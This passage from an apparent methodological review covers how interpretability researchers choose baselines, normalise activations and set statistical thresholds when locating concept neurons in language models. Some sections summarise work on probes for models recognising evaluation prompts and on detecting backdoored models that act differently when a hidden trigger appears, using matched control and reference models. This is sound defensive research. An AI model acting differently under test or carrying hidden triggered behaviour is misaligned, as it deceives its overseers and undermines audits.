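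The second probe's success is harder to interpret. The "conversational tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which are a doubtful substitute for tests. The probe may also have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, since its evaluation used new prompts from the same four sources as its training data.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied only the text around each task. The study paired each of six ways of presenting a task as a test with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. For each of the 36 pairs, Noël took the difference between the two mean activations and measured how well the resulting direction separated test prompts from real requests in a set of 400. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size.

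Noël could make the score rise or fall with model size by changing only the baseline. Across four Qwen2.5 models, with the same test framing, the correlation between score and size was +0.94 when the baseline was one framing of ordinary use, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Four models is a small sample, but the trend for a given pair of framings was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the 400 prompts.

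The directions also changed. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Two directions from the same pair of framings, calculated on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.37. Checking the result only on new tasks would therefore have made it look almost perfectly reliable.

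The 400 prompts also had a format problem. A classifier that used only word counts, without a language model's activations, separated them with an AUROC of 0.993.

### The design of calibrated concept profiles

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tries to control these confounds for individual neurons by generating the prompts with a program. The program keeps the construct under study, such as a loop, fixed and draws everything around it at the rates found in a reference collection of 253,398 public Python files. It also logs each choice. A hand-written template fixes a loop's variable names, nesting and length, so the scores might hold only for that template. In a sample of real code all of these vary, but loops may tend to come with surroundings that the baseline lacks, and the researcher has no record of those surroundings.

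There are three sets of prompts:

- **Set A** contains the construct in its normal role. For `for`, these are loops.
- **Set B** contains the same token outside that role, for example in a comment, in a piece of quoted text or as part of a name. It also includes other grammatical uses, such as `[x for x in items]`, an expression that builds a list and is known as a comprehension. The other statements nearby should be as common as in set A.
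- **Set C** is ordinary code, generated without regard to any particular construct.

Wilam records every neuron's activation at the construct's first token. Set C supplies the neuron's usual mean and spread, calculated separately for different kinds of position in the code, and these convert each activation into a z-score. The neuron's score is then

$$p_j = \text{mean}_A(z_j) - \text{mean}_B(z_j).$$

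Averaging over set A evens out the peculiarities of individual prompts, and subtracting set B removes the response to the word itself. A construct's profile is its list of scores, one for each of the 147,456 neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code.

To find out how much the surroundings affect the profile by chance, Wilam generates sets A and B twice. Each version of a set has 720 prompts, built from eight basic forms of the construct in 90 different surroundings each. The second version keeps the eight forms but draws new surroundings. The noise unit is the distance between the two resulting profiles,

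$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. This distance is 0 for profiles that point the same way and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. The median cosine between the two versions was 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17.

A shift of two noise units is therefore twice as large as the shift from redrawing the surroundings, but it may still be small in absolute terms. The unit also leaves out the variation from choosing eight other forms of the loop, as Wilam acknowledges, so one unit is a fairly low threshold.

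### What moved the profiles on OpenCoder-1.5B

Because the program logs every choice, Wilam could change the mixture of surrounding code without running the model again. For example, doubling the weight of prompts in which the loop sits inside a function gives the average that would result if those prompts were twice as common. Across 188 constructs, re-weighting the logged factors moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, and only four constructs stayed within one unit. The original and re-weighted profiles still had a median cosine of about 0.91, so most of the pattern remained, but the scores depend on the mixture of surrounding code as well as on the construct.

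Prompt length strongly affected the scores for some statements but had little effect for most other constructs. Wilam added code before the construct in 31 cases and checked which neurons' scores changed. The median share of length-sensitive neurons was 2.4%, but the share was 55% for `with`, 49% for `for` and 47% for `if`.

Some of this sensitivity came from the z-scores. The added code moves the construct later in the prompt, where Wilam's method compares the neuron with a different mean and spread. When Wilam kept the original mean and spread, the shares fell to 40%, 31% and 31%. Even then, nearly a third of the neurons for `for` were sensitive to how much code came before it.

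Wilam did not fully match the surrounding statements in sets A and B. The aim was for the share of prompts containing any given companion construct, such as a comparison near a loop, to differ by no more than 15 percentage points between the sets. For the eight statements that can have companions, the largest gap for each statement was between 19 and 68 points. Re-weighting set B to remove the gaps moved the profile of `for` by 2.95 noise units and that of `with` by 5.50. The data did not allow this correction for the other six statements.

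The shift did not always change which neurons scored highest. Wilam compared the top 5% of neurons before and after the correction. The two `for` sets agreed about as well as sets from repeated draws. The two `with` sets shared 77% of their neurons, compared with 92–94% for repeated draws. A confound can thus change a profile measurably with little effect on the top of the ranking, or it can change both, so researchers have to check each case. Wilam reports the uncorrected profiles because the correction relies on only a fifth to a third of the prompts and makes the results less repeatable.

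Token identity had a larger effect. OpenCoder has separate tokens, with unrelated vectors, for `for` at the left margin and for an indented `for`. Although both tokens start loops, the sets of neurons scoring in the top 5% for each overlapped by only 49%, compared with about 84% for repeated draws and 5% by chance. The overlap between loops and comprehensions, which use the word in different roles, was about 25%. So neither the word nor its role alone determines which neurons score highest.

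Set B also has a weakness. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at `for` cannot depend on the rest of the line. Any difference between sets A and B at that position must come from earlier text, such as the mark that opens a comment. Across all constructs, only 1.8% of set B uses the token in another grammatical role, and the rest places it in comments, quoted text or names. A neuron that is active in ordinary code but inactive in comments and quoted text could therefore score highly for `for`, `while` and `import`, much as the block neuron does in the example above.

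Wilam's results are compatible with this, because the top neurons for `for` are concentrated among those that also rank highly for many other constructs. But these neurons might equally process Python grammar in general, and we can't tell from the profile which explanation is right. All these results also come from one model and one programming language.

### Another model as the baseline

Comparing two models on the same prompts removes every confound in the prompts, because tokens, positions, length and format are identical. But individual neurons can be compared this way only if the models are related. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so each of its neurons has a counterpart in the base model. Neurons in separately trained models don't correspond like this, because the neurons in an MLP block can be in any order without changing the block's output.

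Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this kind of baseline to find out what a model was fine-tuned on. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works on the residual stream, not on neurons. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences across the samples. They then insert this average difference into another prompt to see which words it makes the model predict, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations as that model generates text.

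The activation differences were easy to interpret. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its difference on unrelated text led to predictions such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Minder and colleagues gave the results for 33 fine-tuned models to an AI agent, which could also ask each model up to five questions. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences did so for 39%.

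The subtraction removes what the two models share and leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, which here seems to be mostly the topic. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit and add the topic to their activations all the time, because every training document was about it. When they removed the difference from the fine-tuned model's activations, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two of three models.

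Mixing unrelated text into the training data also made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of unrelated and original text, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. A strong difference from the base model may therefore reflect a narrow training set more than the behaviour the researcher cares about.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 small models. They used seven training methods to give models the same odd habit, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that the habit appeared about equally often, but how easily they could detect it from the activations still varied widely from method to method.

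One remedy is to compare the model with a more closely matched one. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) study backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They argue that a comparison with the base model alone can't show whether a method has detected the backdoor or just the fine-tuning. For each backdoored model, they therefore trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that had ranked the trigger near the top of its results ranked it just as highly for the control, which had no backdoor.

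An auditor who doesn't know the training data can't build such a control. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a substitute. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on about ten thousand harmless prompts. This reference model should learn how the suspect handles ordinary requests, but it gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The anomaly score of a new prompt $x$ is the remaining distance between the two models, added up over the layers $l$:

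$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert.$$

A variant uses the cosine instead of the distance. In one test, the suspect model produced quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. With the cosine score, such prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. Prompts about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession also stood out. As a group, they scored 6.1 standard deviations above average in a set of 518 groups on varied subjects, written without knowledge of the trigger. An auditor could use such a result to guess the trigger.

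The reference subtracts much more than an unmodified base model does, including the harmless effects of fine-tuning on ordinary prompts, but it leaves in differences that the training prompts didn't cover. Haselhorst and colleagues note that two independently trained chat models can differ in how they refuse harmful requests, which raises the score on such requests even if nobody has tampered with the suspect model. If the hidden behaviour also occurs on ordinary prompts, the reference will learn it and the subtraction will remove it. Like other scores for whole inputs, this one doesn't locate the behaviour in particular neurons.

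### The case for simple baselines

Elaborate baselines require many prompts. Wilam's complete set has 569,270, while *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) searches for neurons with eight messages, each with one guarded and one eager reply of similar length. Wilam's results suggest that the number of prompts matters less than their design. In the 31 constructs tested, a median of 56 prompts was enough to produce a profile with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the profile from all 720 prompts.

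Simple differences are also fairly stable. In all 23 comparisons in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), mean differences agreed better between two halves of the data than the weights of trained classifiers did. Noël's directions were almost perfectly stable in this sense too, but they still depended heavily on the framing. A difference can also be stable and still combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that mean differences often do this, and it separates the concepts with a more elaborate method.

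The better argument for contrasts that take little compute is that researchers can run several. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing so for activation patching when a task can vary in more than one way. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to neurons involved in judging grammar. The researchers searched for these neurons using ordinary sentences, then replaced the words with invented ones and searched again. The two searches found many of the same neurons, so those neurons can't simply be responding to particular words.

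Adding more contrasts helps only if they differ in the right respect. Noël estimated how reliably the evaluation-awareness score could rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.8 is a common standard. The usual design, with one pair of framings, reached 0.018. Adding unlimited tasks would raise this to only 0.021, while adding unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. Similarly, comparing a hundred more loops with a hundred more English sentences would not change the result for the code neuron.

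Keeping only the neurons that pass every contrast can also be too strict, because some neurons may respond to a concept only in certain contexts. If Wilam had required a neuron to rank in the top 5% both for loops at the left margin and for indented loops, about half of the neurons in each set would have dropped out.

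## Normalisation and the unit of a difference

Even with a perfect baseline, ranking neurons by their differences requires a unit that means the same thing for every neuron. This is the second premise, and raw activations don't satisfy it. Wilam points out that a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron whose activation usually varies by tenths and negligible for one whose activation varies by tens. Dividing each difference by the neuron's own spread, as a z-score does, removes this problem but introduces others, and it can rank quite different neurons highest.

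### Why raw activations differ in scale

Part of a neuron's scale is arbitrary, because a larger activation combined with a proportionally smaller value vector gives the same output. The gated MLP blocks of most current models add a second reason. There, each neuron has two input vectors, $g_j$ and $u_j$, and its activation is

$$a_j = f(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j).$$

For large positive $x$, $f(x)$ is close to $x$, so doubling the neuron's input can make its activation four times as large. This makes extreme values more common than in a normal distribution. If the two factors were independent and normally distributed, their product would lie more than four standard deviations from its mean about 0.6% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as a normally distributed activation would.

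An activation's scale also depends on its position in the prompt. Wilam's example is the Python function `len`, which can appear in the first line of a short program or twenty lines into a long one. A neuron's usual level and spread differ between these two positions even though the token is the same, just as they differ between a keyword and a variable name.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

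A few numbers inside a transformer, called massive activations, can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. They appear in a handful of entries of the residual stream, often called outlier dimensions, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their discovery to work on GPT-2 in 2021. A few very active neurons produce most of the extreme values in these entries, which are not themselves neurons in the sense used here.

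In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained seven-billion-parameter models in several ways and recorded the largest activation in each. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Training or design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 9.5 |
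| Ungated MLP blocks | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 153 | 10.0 |

Leaving out weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, more than tripled the largest activation. Adding an extra normalisation step cut it to a seventh. Neither change affected perplexity much. The size of a model's largest activations is therefore a poor guide to how well the model works, and a ranking of units by raw size partly reflects how the model was built and trained.

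Massive activations occur at very few tokens, mainly the first token of a prompt and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun and colleagues found that over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced them when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same transformation to it in every prompt. This pushes its vector towards a direction that one or two early blocks greatly amplify. The extreme values then stay in the residual stream until one or more late blocks cancel them by adding opposite values.

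Researchers disagree about how the amplification works. Sun and colleagues explain it by assuming that $f$ leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked six models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* and found the assumption roughly true only for Llama-2-7B. They trace the effect to a single entry of the MLP block's input vector. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is entry 894, which averages about 8.8 at the first token. In their example, no other entry reaches 2.

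To test the explanation, Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers. Its output contained massive activations when the largest number was in entry 894, but not when it was in either of two other entries. Almost all the effect of a large value in entry 894 passes through one neuron, neuron 1417 in the second layer. Its activation grows with the square of the entry, which is how a moderate 8.8 leads to residual-stream values of about 400. In the other five models, two or three neurons share this role. All of these neurons are in layers two to five, even in a model with 64 layers.

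The depth at which extreme values appear depends on the unit under study. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them in the residual stream from the shallow through the middle layers, but in neuron activations only in a few shallow and deep layers. Ranking neurons by raw difference could therefore select ones near the start or end of the network for almost any concept, while ranking residual-stream entries the same way could select outliers in the middle layers. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) also found large values near the first and last layers of most gated models, but none in ungated ones. This difference between gated and ungated models doesn't hold in general, since Sun and colleagues' ungated model reached a value of 3,369 and *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) also reports spikes in ungated blocks.

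Newer designs can show a different pattern. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H, which use full attention in only some of their layers, the values rise near those layers. Some changes to the architecture do not remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when small models had a separate, protected channel for their answer, the same kind of outlier reappeared there.

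These outliers can create differences that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 400 at the first token and zero everywhere else, and that a researcher averages over all tokens. If the target prompts have 50 tokens and the baseline prompts have 100, the averages are 8 and 4. The raw difference of 4 is large enough to rank the neuron above many that do respond to the concept. Leaving out the first token removes the worst cases but not all of them. In GPT-2 Medium, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024), some residual-stream entries are outliers at every position, though they are most extreme at the first.

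### Near-silent neurons and heavy tails

Z-scores favour neurons that hardly vary on the baseline. If a neuron's activation is exactly constant there, the spread is zero, and the z-score exists only because researchers add a small constant to the denominator. With the constant of $10^{-6}$ that Yona and colleagues use, a rise of 0.001 gives

$$z = \frac{0.001}{0 + 0.000001} = 1{,}000.$$

A neuron with a spread of 0.5 would need a rise of 500 to match it. The effect compounds in the stability score that Yona and colleagues use for ranking, because that score divides by a second spread. If the neuron's activation is 0.001 on both prompts about an entity, its score is a trillion.

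How often this happens depends on the activation function and the size of the baseline. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every baseline prompt is exactly constant across the baseline. If a neuron is active on one ordinary prompt in a thousand, the chance that it is inactive on all 399 baseline prompts is about 67%. In gated models with a smoother function, neurons should rarely be exactly constant, but a very small spread has the same effect to a lesser degree.

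Heavy tails cause the opposite error. Suppose that 99 of a neuron's 100 baseline activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other is 100. This could happen if a researcher pools all the tokens of a 100-token prompt, including the first. That one value raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to about 10. An activation of 5, higher than almost all the others, then has a z-score of only 0.4.

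A robust score replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

$$z_{\text{robust}} = \frac{a - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. One extreme value among a hundred barely changes either median, so the same activation of 5 scores about 5.

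### What the remedies give up

The next table gives the difference in five units for this heavy-tailed neuron, the constant neuron, and a third whose activations are normally distributed with a large spread. The last column gives the share of baseline activations below the new activation. Bold marks the neuron that ranks first in each unit.

| Neuron | Baseline | New activation | Raw difference | z-score | z-score, spread at least 0.1 | Robust score | Rank |
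|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | mean 0, sd 20 | 10 | **10** | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 69% |
| Near-silent | always 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | **1,000** | 0.01 | **1,000** | **100%** |
| Heavy-tailed | 99 values near 0, one of 100 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 99% |

Setting a minimum value for the spread keeps the near-silent neuron from ranking first, but the heavy-tailed neuron still ranks below the other active neuron. A robust score corrects for the heavy tail but not for near-silence. The heavy-tailed neuron ranks first only if the researcher uses both.

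The floor also brings back the arbitrary scale that z-scores were meant to remove. An activation of 0.001 can still matter, because the neuron's value vector may be thousands of times longer than another's. Multiplying the activation by the length of the value vector would solve this, since rescaling a neuron changes the two in opposite directions. Mao and colleagues include that length when they compare neurons' contributions. In Wilam's data, setting the floor in three different ways hardly changed the profiles, moving them by at most 0.035 noise units, although a small shift in a whole profile could still hide a large change in a few near-silent neurons.

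Robust scores discard information about rare, strong activations, which may be central to a neuron's function. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on more than half of the baseline, its median and MAD are both zero, and the score depends entirely on the constant in the denominator. This could be the usual case, because Geva and colleagues found that a typical text activates at most half of a layer's neurons. The median over the target prompts has a similar drawback, since a neuron that is strongly active on 40% of them and inactive on the rest has a target median of zero.

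Ranks avoid the choice of scale, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares a rank-based measure with one in raw units. The study looks for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations differ across seven languages, using only the first factor of the activation, $f(x \cdot g_j)$. Its main measure is the overlap between two languages' activation distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which depends only on the order of the activations, selected almost the same neurons as the overlap did. The Wasserstein distance, which measures in raw units how far the activations would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, selected a very different set.

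| Measure | Neurons selected | Agreement with overlap | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 2,972 | 1.00 | 198 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 2,970 | 0.99 | 201 |
| Energy distance (raw units) | 4,797 | 0.58 | 120 |
| Wasserstein (raw units) | 5,603 | 0.47 | 81 |

Agreement is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Selectivity is how many times more predictions worsen in a neuron's own language than in the others when its activation is replaced with its average over the other languages. The measures in raw units ranked the neurons with the largest variance first. Their larger sets explain only part of the gap in selectivity, because cutting the Wasserstein set to its top 2,972 neurons raised selectivity to just 117. The cut also reduced the damage to predictions in the neurons' own languages, so the top of that ranking did not contain the most effective neurons.

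Ranks, however, discard the size of a difference. Once every target activation exceeds every baseline activation, the rank score is at its maximum, whether the gap is three standard deviations or thirty. A near-silent neuron can therefore get the maximum score from a rise of 0.001 in activation. With a few dozen prompts, many neurons may tie for the maximum, and the researcher then needs another measure to order them.

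The frequency with which a neuron's activation is positive is also independent of scale, but in a gated model it depends on whether the researcher counts the first factor, $f(x \cdot g_j)$, or the complete activation. In Llama-3.1-8B the first factor is positive about 25% of the time, and the frequency varies between languages. The complete activation is positive almost exactly half the time in every layer, so its sign carries little information. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* selected neurons by the complete activation instead of the first factor, two frequency-based methods lost 80% and 89% of their selectivity, while the overlap measure lost 29%.

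Whitening goes further than the other remedies by allowing for correlations between neurons. It multiplies the list of mean differences by the inverse of the covariance matrix, $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. Wilam notes that this turns a profile into a known kind of linear probe. The result is good for separating two sets of prompts, but an entry of $w$ no longer describes one neuron's response. Take two neurons with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, whose activations rise on the target prompts by 1 and 0.8. Their whitened values are

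$$\frac{1 - 0.9(0.8)}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 1.47, \qquad \frac{0.8 - 0.9(1)}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx -0.53.$$

The second neuron gets a negative value even though it is more active on the target prompts, because its activity rises less than expected from the first neuron's rise. Whitening is also impractical across a whole model. The covariance matrix for the 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B has nearly 11 billion distinct entries.

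### A separate unit for each kind of position

To correct for differences between positions, Wilam measures each neuron's usual mean and spread separately for 20 kinds of position. Each kind combines one of four classes of token (keywords, names, symbols, and line breaks or indentation) with one fifth of the prompt. A rise of two units at a keyword near the end of a program is then a rise of twice the neuron's usual spread for such keywords.

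Merging these categories changed which neurons ranked highest, and the class of token mattered more than the band. Wilam compared the top 5% of neurons under several coarser units with the top 5% under the full set of 20. Depending on the unit, the median overlap was between 0.73 and 0.87, and between 78 and 167 of the 169 constructs had less overlap than two draws of the prompts had with each other.

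This shows that the unit affects the result, but not that the finer unit is better at finding neurons the model uses. Wilam also set the selected neurons to zero and measured how much more this raised the loss than zeroing random neurons did, on tokens that the construct's grammar fixes. Late in training, the median difference was 0.40 for neurons selected with the 20 units and 0.73 for neurons selected with a single pooled unit. Wilam attributes this to the finer unit leaving out neurons that are large only because of their position, since removing large neurons does more damage. If that is right, the pooled unit finds neurons that matter more to the model's predictions but have less to do with the construct.

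Some conclusions hold when the unit changes. Wilam grouped constructs by how many of their top neurons they shared. Built-in functions tended to group together, as did exceptions, but grammatical categories such as statements and expressions did not emerge. The same kinds of category appeared when a single pooled unit replaced the 20 units.

Finer units need more data, because every neuron requires a reliable estimate of spread for every kind of position. For OpenCoder-1.5B, that means estimating 2.95 million pairs of means and spreads. Finer units can also remove real signal. If a neuron tracks how far into a program the model has read, normalising separately within each fifth of the prompt treats much of that response as ordinary variation.

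### Growing and shrinking at the same time

The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Wilam ran the same prompts through checkpoints, copies of OpenCoder saved during training, and measured the overall size of each construct's profile. Over training, the standardised size rose for 144 of 169 constructs, while the raw size, computed from the same activations, fell for 148. For `for` loops, the raw size fell from 184.5 at the first checkpoint to 96.0 at the end, while the standardised size rose from 239.6 to 251.5. The usual spread of the neurons' activations had also shrunk, so the smaller response was a larger multiple of that spread.

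Wilam's rule is to use standardised units to decide which neurons respond and raw units to report how large the response is. But the fall in raw size does not by itself show that the model's response to loops became weaker, because training can make a neuron's activations smaller and its value vector longer, which would leave its effect on the residual stream unchanged.

### What "early layers" owes to the unit

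All these problems affect statements about depth, because scale, spread and extreme values vary from layer to layer. In Wilam's data, leaving out the last layer changed the layer of largest response for 41% of constructs, so the last layer must have had the largest response for those constructs. Yet the top neurons for `for` appear in all 24 layers, and the median depth for keywords is about layer 11. A researcher could therefore fairly report "the last layer" when looking for the layer of largest response, or "the middle of the network" when looking for the average depth.

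Using a separate unit for each layer can hide differences between layers. If a researcher divides every difference by the typical spread in its layer, a layer that responds more strongly but also varies more may no longer stand out. Selecting the top 1% of neurons within each layer takes the same share from every layer, so the distribution of the selected neurons across layers cannot be evidence about where the concept is.

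Normalisation may also contribute to the finding that 99% of top neurons for people and places are in the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues' score rises when a neuron's activation varies little, either across prompts about the same entity or on the baseline. Their prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", share the name and differ in one earlier word. In early layers, attention has had few chances to add information about that word to the vector at "Trump", so activations there probably vary less. This raises the score even if the difference from the baseline is no larger.

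The baseline could have the same effect. It measures each neuron's spread at the end of fragments such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", where the last word is not a name. An early neuron that responds to particular names may barely activate on a word like "in", and so have a very small baseline spread.

These effects are unlikely to explain the whole result. If the lack of context were all that mattered, the first layer should dominate, but it contains only 16 of the top 200 neurons in Yona and colleagues' list. The same score also gave a broader and generally deeper distribution in four models from other families, so it doesn't concentrate the top neurons in the early layers of every model.

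A researcher could test how much the result depends on the unit of the difference without running the model again, by ranking neurons from the recorded activations by raw difference, Cohen's $d$ and a robust score, then comparing the layers where the top neurons fall. The researcher could also apply the original score to pairs of prompts that share an ordinary word instead of a name. If the neurons selected this way were also concentrated in the first six layers, that depth would reflect how the score treats repeated words. Without such checks, the result shows where activations are most consistent relative to their usual spread, which need not be where the model identifies the person or place.

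## From scores to a set of neurons

Once every neuron has a score, researchers commonly keep a fixed share, such as the top 1%. In OpenCoder-1.5B, this rule always returns 1,475 of the 147,456 neurons, even if both sets of prompts are random samples of the same text and no neuron responds to any difference between them. The rule therefore provides no evidence for the third premise, that the top of the ranking isn't a product of chance or selection.

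### Thresholds for many neurons at once

A threshold on the score can select no neurons, but with this many neurons the threshold has to be very strict. Suppose that no neuron responds to the concept and the scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, as t statistics roughly do with a hundred prompts in each set. The table shows how many neurons each rule selects. A p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference.

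| Rule | Minimum score, in either direction | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1.96 | 7,373 |
| Top 1% | 2.58 | 1,475 |
| p below 0.001 | 3.29 | about 147 on average |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 5.10 | none, 95% of the time |

The largest of 147,456 such scores is about 4.5 on average. A score that high would be strong evidence for a neuron picked in advance, because the probability of it is only about one in 300,000, but the top neuron in a ranking can be expected to score that high by chance alone.

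The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each neuron needs a p-value below 0.05/147,456, or about one in three million. This rule misses many neurons that do respond. With a hundred prompts per set, a neuron whose true $d$ is 0.5 has an expected $t$ of about 3.5 and passes only about 6% of the time.

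The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons, to a chosen level $q$. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

and keeps the first $i$ neurons. Suppose that $q$ is 10% and 1,475 neurons have p-values below 0.001. Chance would account for about 147 of them, a tenth, so the procedure keeps them all. If only 200 neurons had passed, chance could account for nearly three quarters, and the procedure would demand smaller p-values. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that researchers often prefer this approach for exploratory work.

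Correlations between neurons complicate both corrections. If the 147,456 neurons formed 1,000 groups of about 147, with identical activations within each group, a threshold of 0.001 would still pass 147 neurons by chance on average. But it would pass none 37% of the time, one whole group 37% of the time, and two or more groups otherwise. Bonferroni would remain valid but be much too strict, because it would correct for 147,456 tests when only 1,000 were distinct. The false discovery rate is an average over repeated experiments, so the share of false positives in a single experiment could be far higher.

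The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of correlation. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), which tests 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons, therefore uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which covers them all. For $m$ tests, this version divides the threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which makes it about 12.5 times as strict for the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B.

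No correction helps if the p-values themselves are wrong, and they will be if the researcher treats related prompts as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Prompts built from templates invite the same mistake. Wilam's 720 prompts per set, for instance, share eight basic forms, with 90 prompts to each. If a neuron's activations on prompts of the same form have a correlation of just 0.1, the set is worth

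$$\frac{720}{1 + (90-1)\times 0.1} \approx 73$$

independent prompts. A $t$ calculated from 720 is then about three times too large, and a neuron that seems to pass the Bonferroni threshold at 5.1 has a true $t$ of 1.6.

Wilam doesn't use significance levels. To measure uncertainty, the method resamples whole forms instead of individual prompts and recalculates the profile each time. Eight forms are few for this purpose, and the resulting intervals were still too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5 for 33 of the 188 constructs.

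### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

Circular analysis, or "double dipping", means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with biological neurons. Researchers find no overall change in firing rates after a manipulation, so they group the neurons by their activity before it. The neurons with low initial activity show an increase. They would probably do so even if the manipulation had no effect, because an unusually low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

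Ranking neurons has the same effect on a larger scale. In the example where no neuron responds, the top neuron has a $t$ of about 4.5, which corresponds to a $d$ of 0.64 with a hundred prompts per set. The 1% of neurons with the highest signed scores have an average $d$ of about 0.38. A researcher who reported these figures would seem to have found small to medium effects in more than a thousand neurons, but the same neurons would have an average $d$ of zero on new prompts.

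The remedy is to select neurons on some prompts and measure their responses on others. Li, Cao and colleagues did this in *Truth Neurons* (2025) to find neurons that help language models distinguish true from false answers. They scored neurons by their estimated contribution to each answer, not by their activations. They selected neurons on half of the questions and ran the statistical tests on the other half, with a Bonferroni correction. But they had to tune one selection threshold by hand for each model, and the number of selected neurons ranged from 35 to 655. Tuning a threshold by checking its effect on the test questions would reintroduce the circularity.

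The held-out prompts must also differ enough from the ones used for selection. If both sets contain the same eight forms of a loop, a neuron that responds to a quirk of one form will pass in both. Holding out whole forms avoids this. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes a similar approach, choosing 12 neurons using one wording of a question, then testing them on rephrasings and other questions.

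Sometimes there is no data to hold out, for example when a researcher wants to explain how a network processed a single input. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) handles this case by accounting for the selection step when calculating the p-value. For neuron scores, generating more prompts to hold out is usually simpler.

### Shuffled labels, split halves and untrained networks

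A null test applies the whole method to data in which the concept can't make a difference, to see how large a result it gives anyway. Wilam ran two such tests on 31 constructs. One shuffles the labels, so each set randomly mixes prompts that contain the construct with prompts that use the same word in another role. The other compares two halves of a single set.

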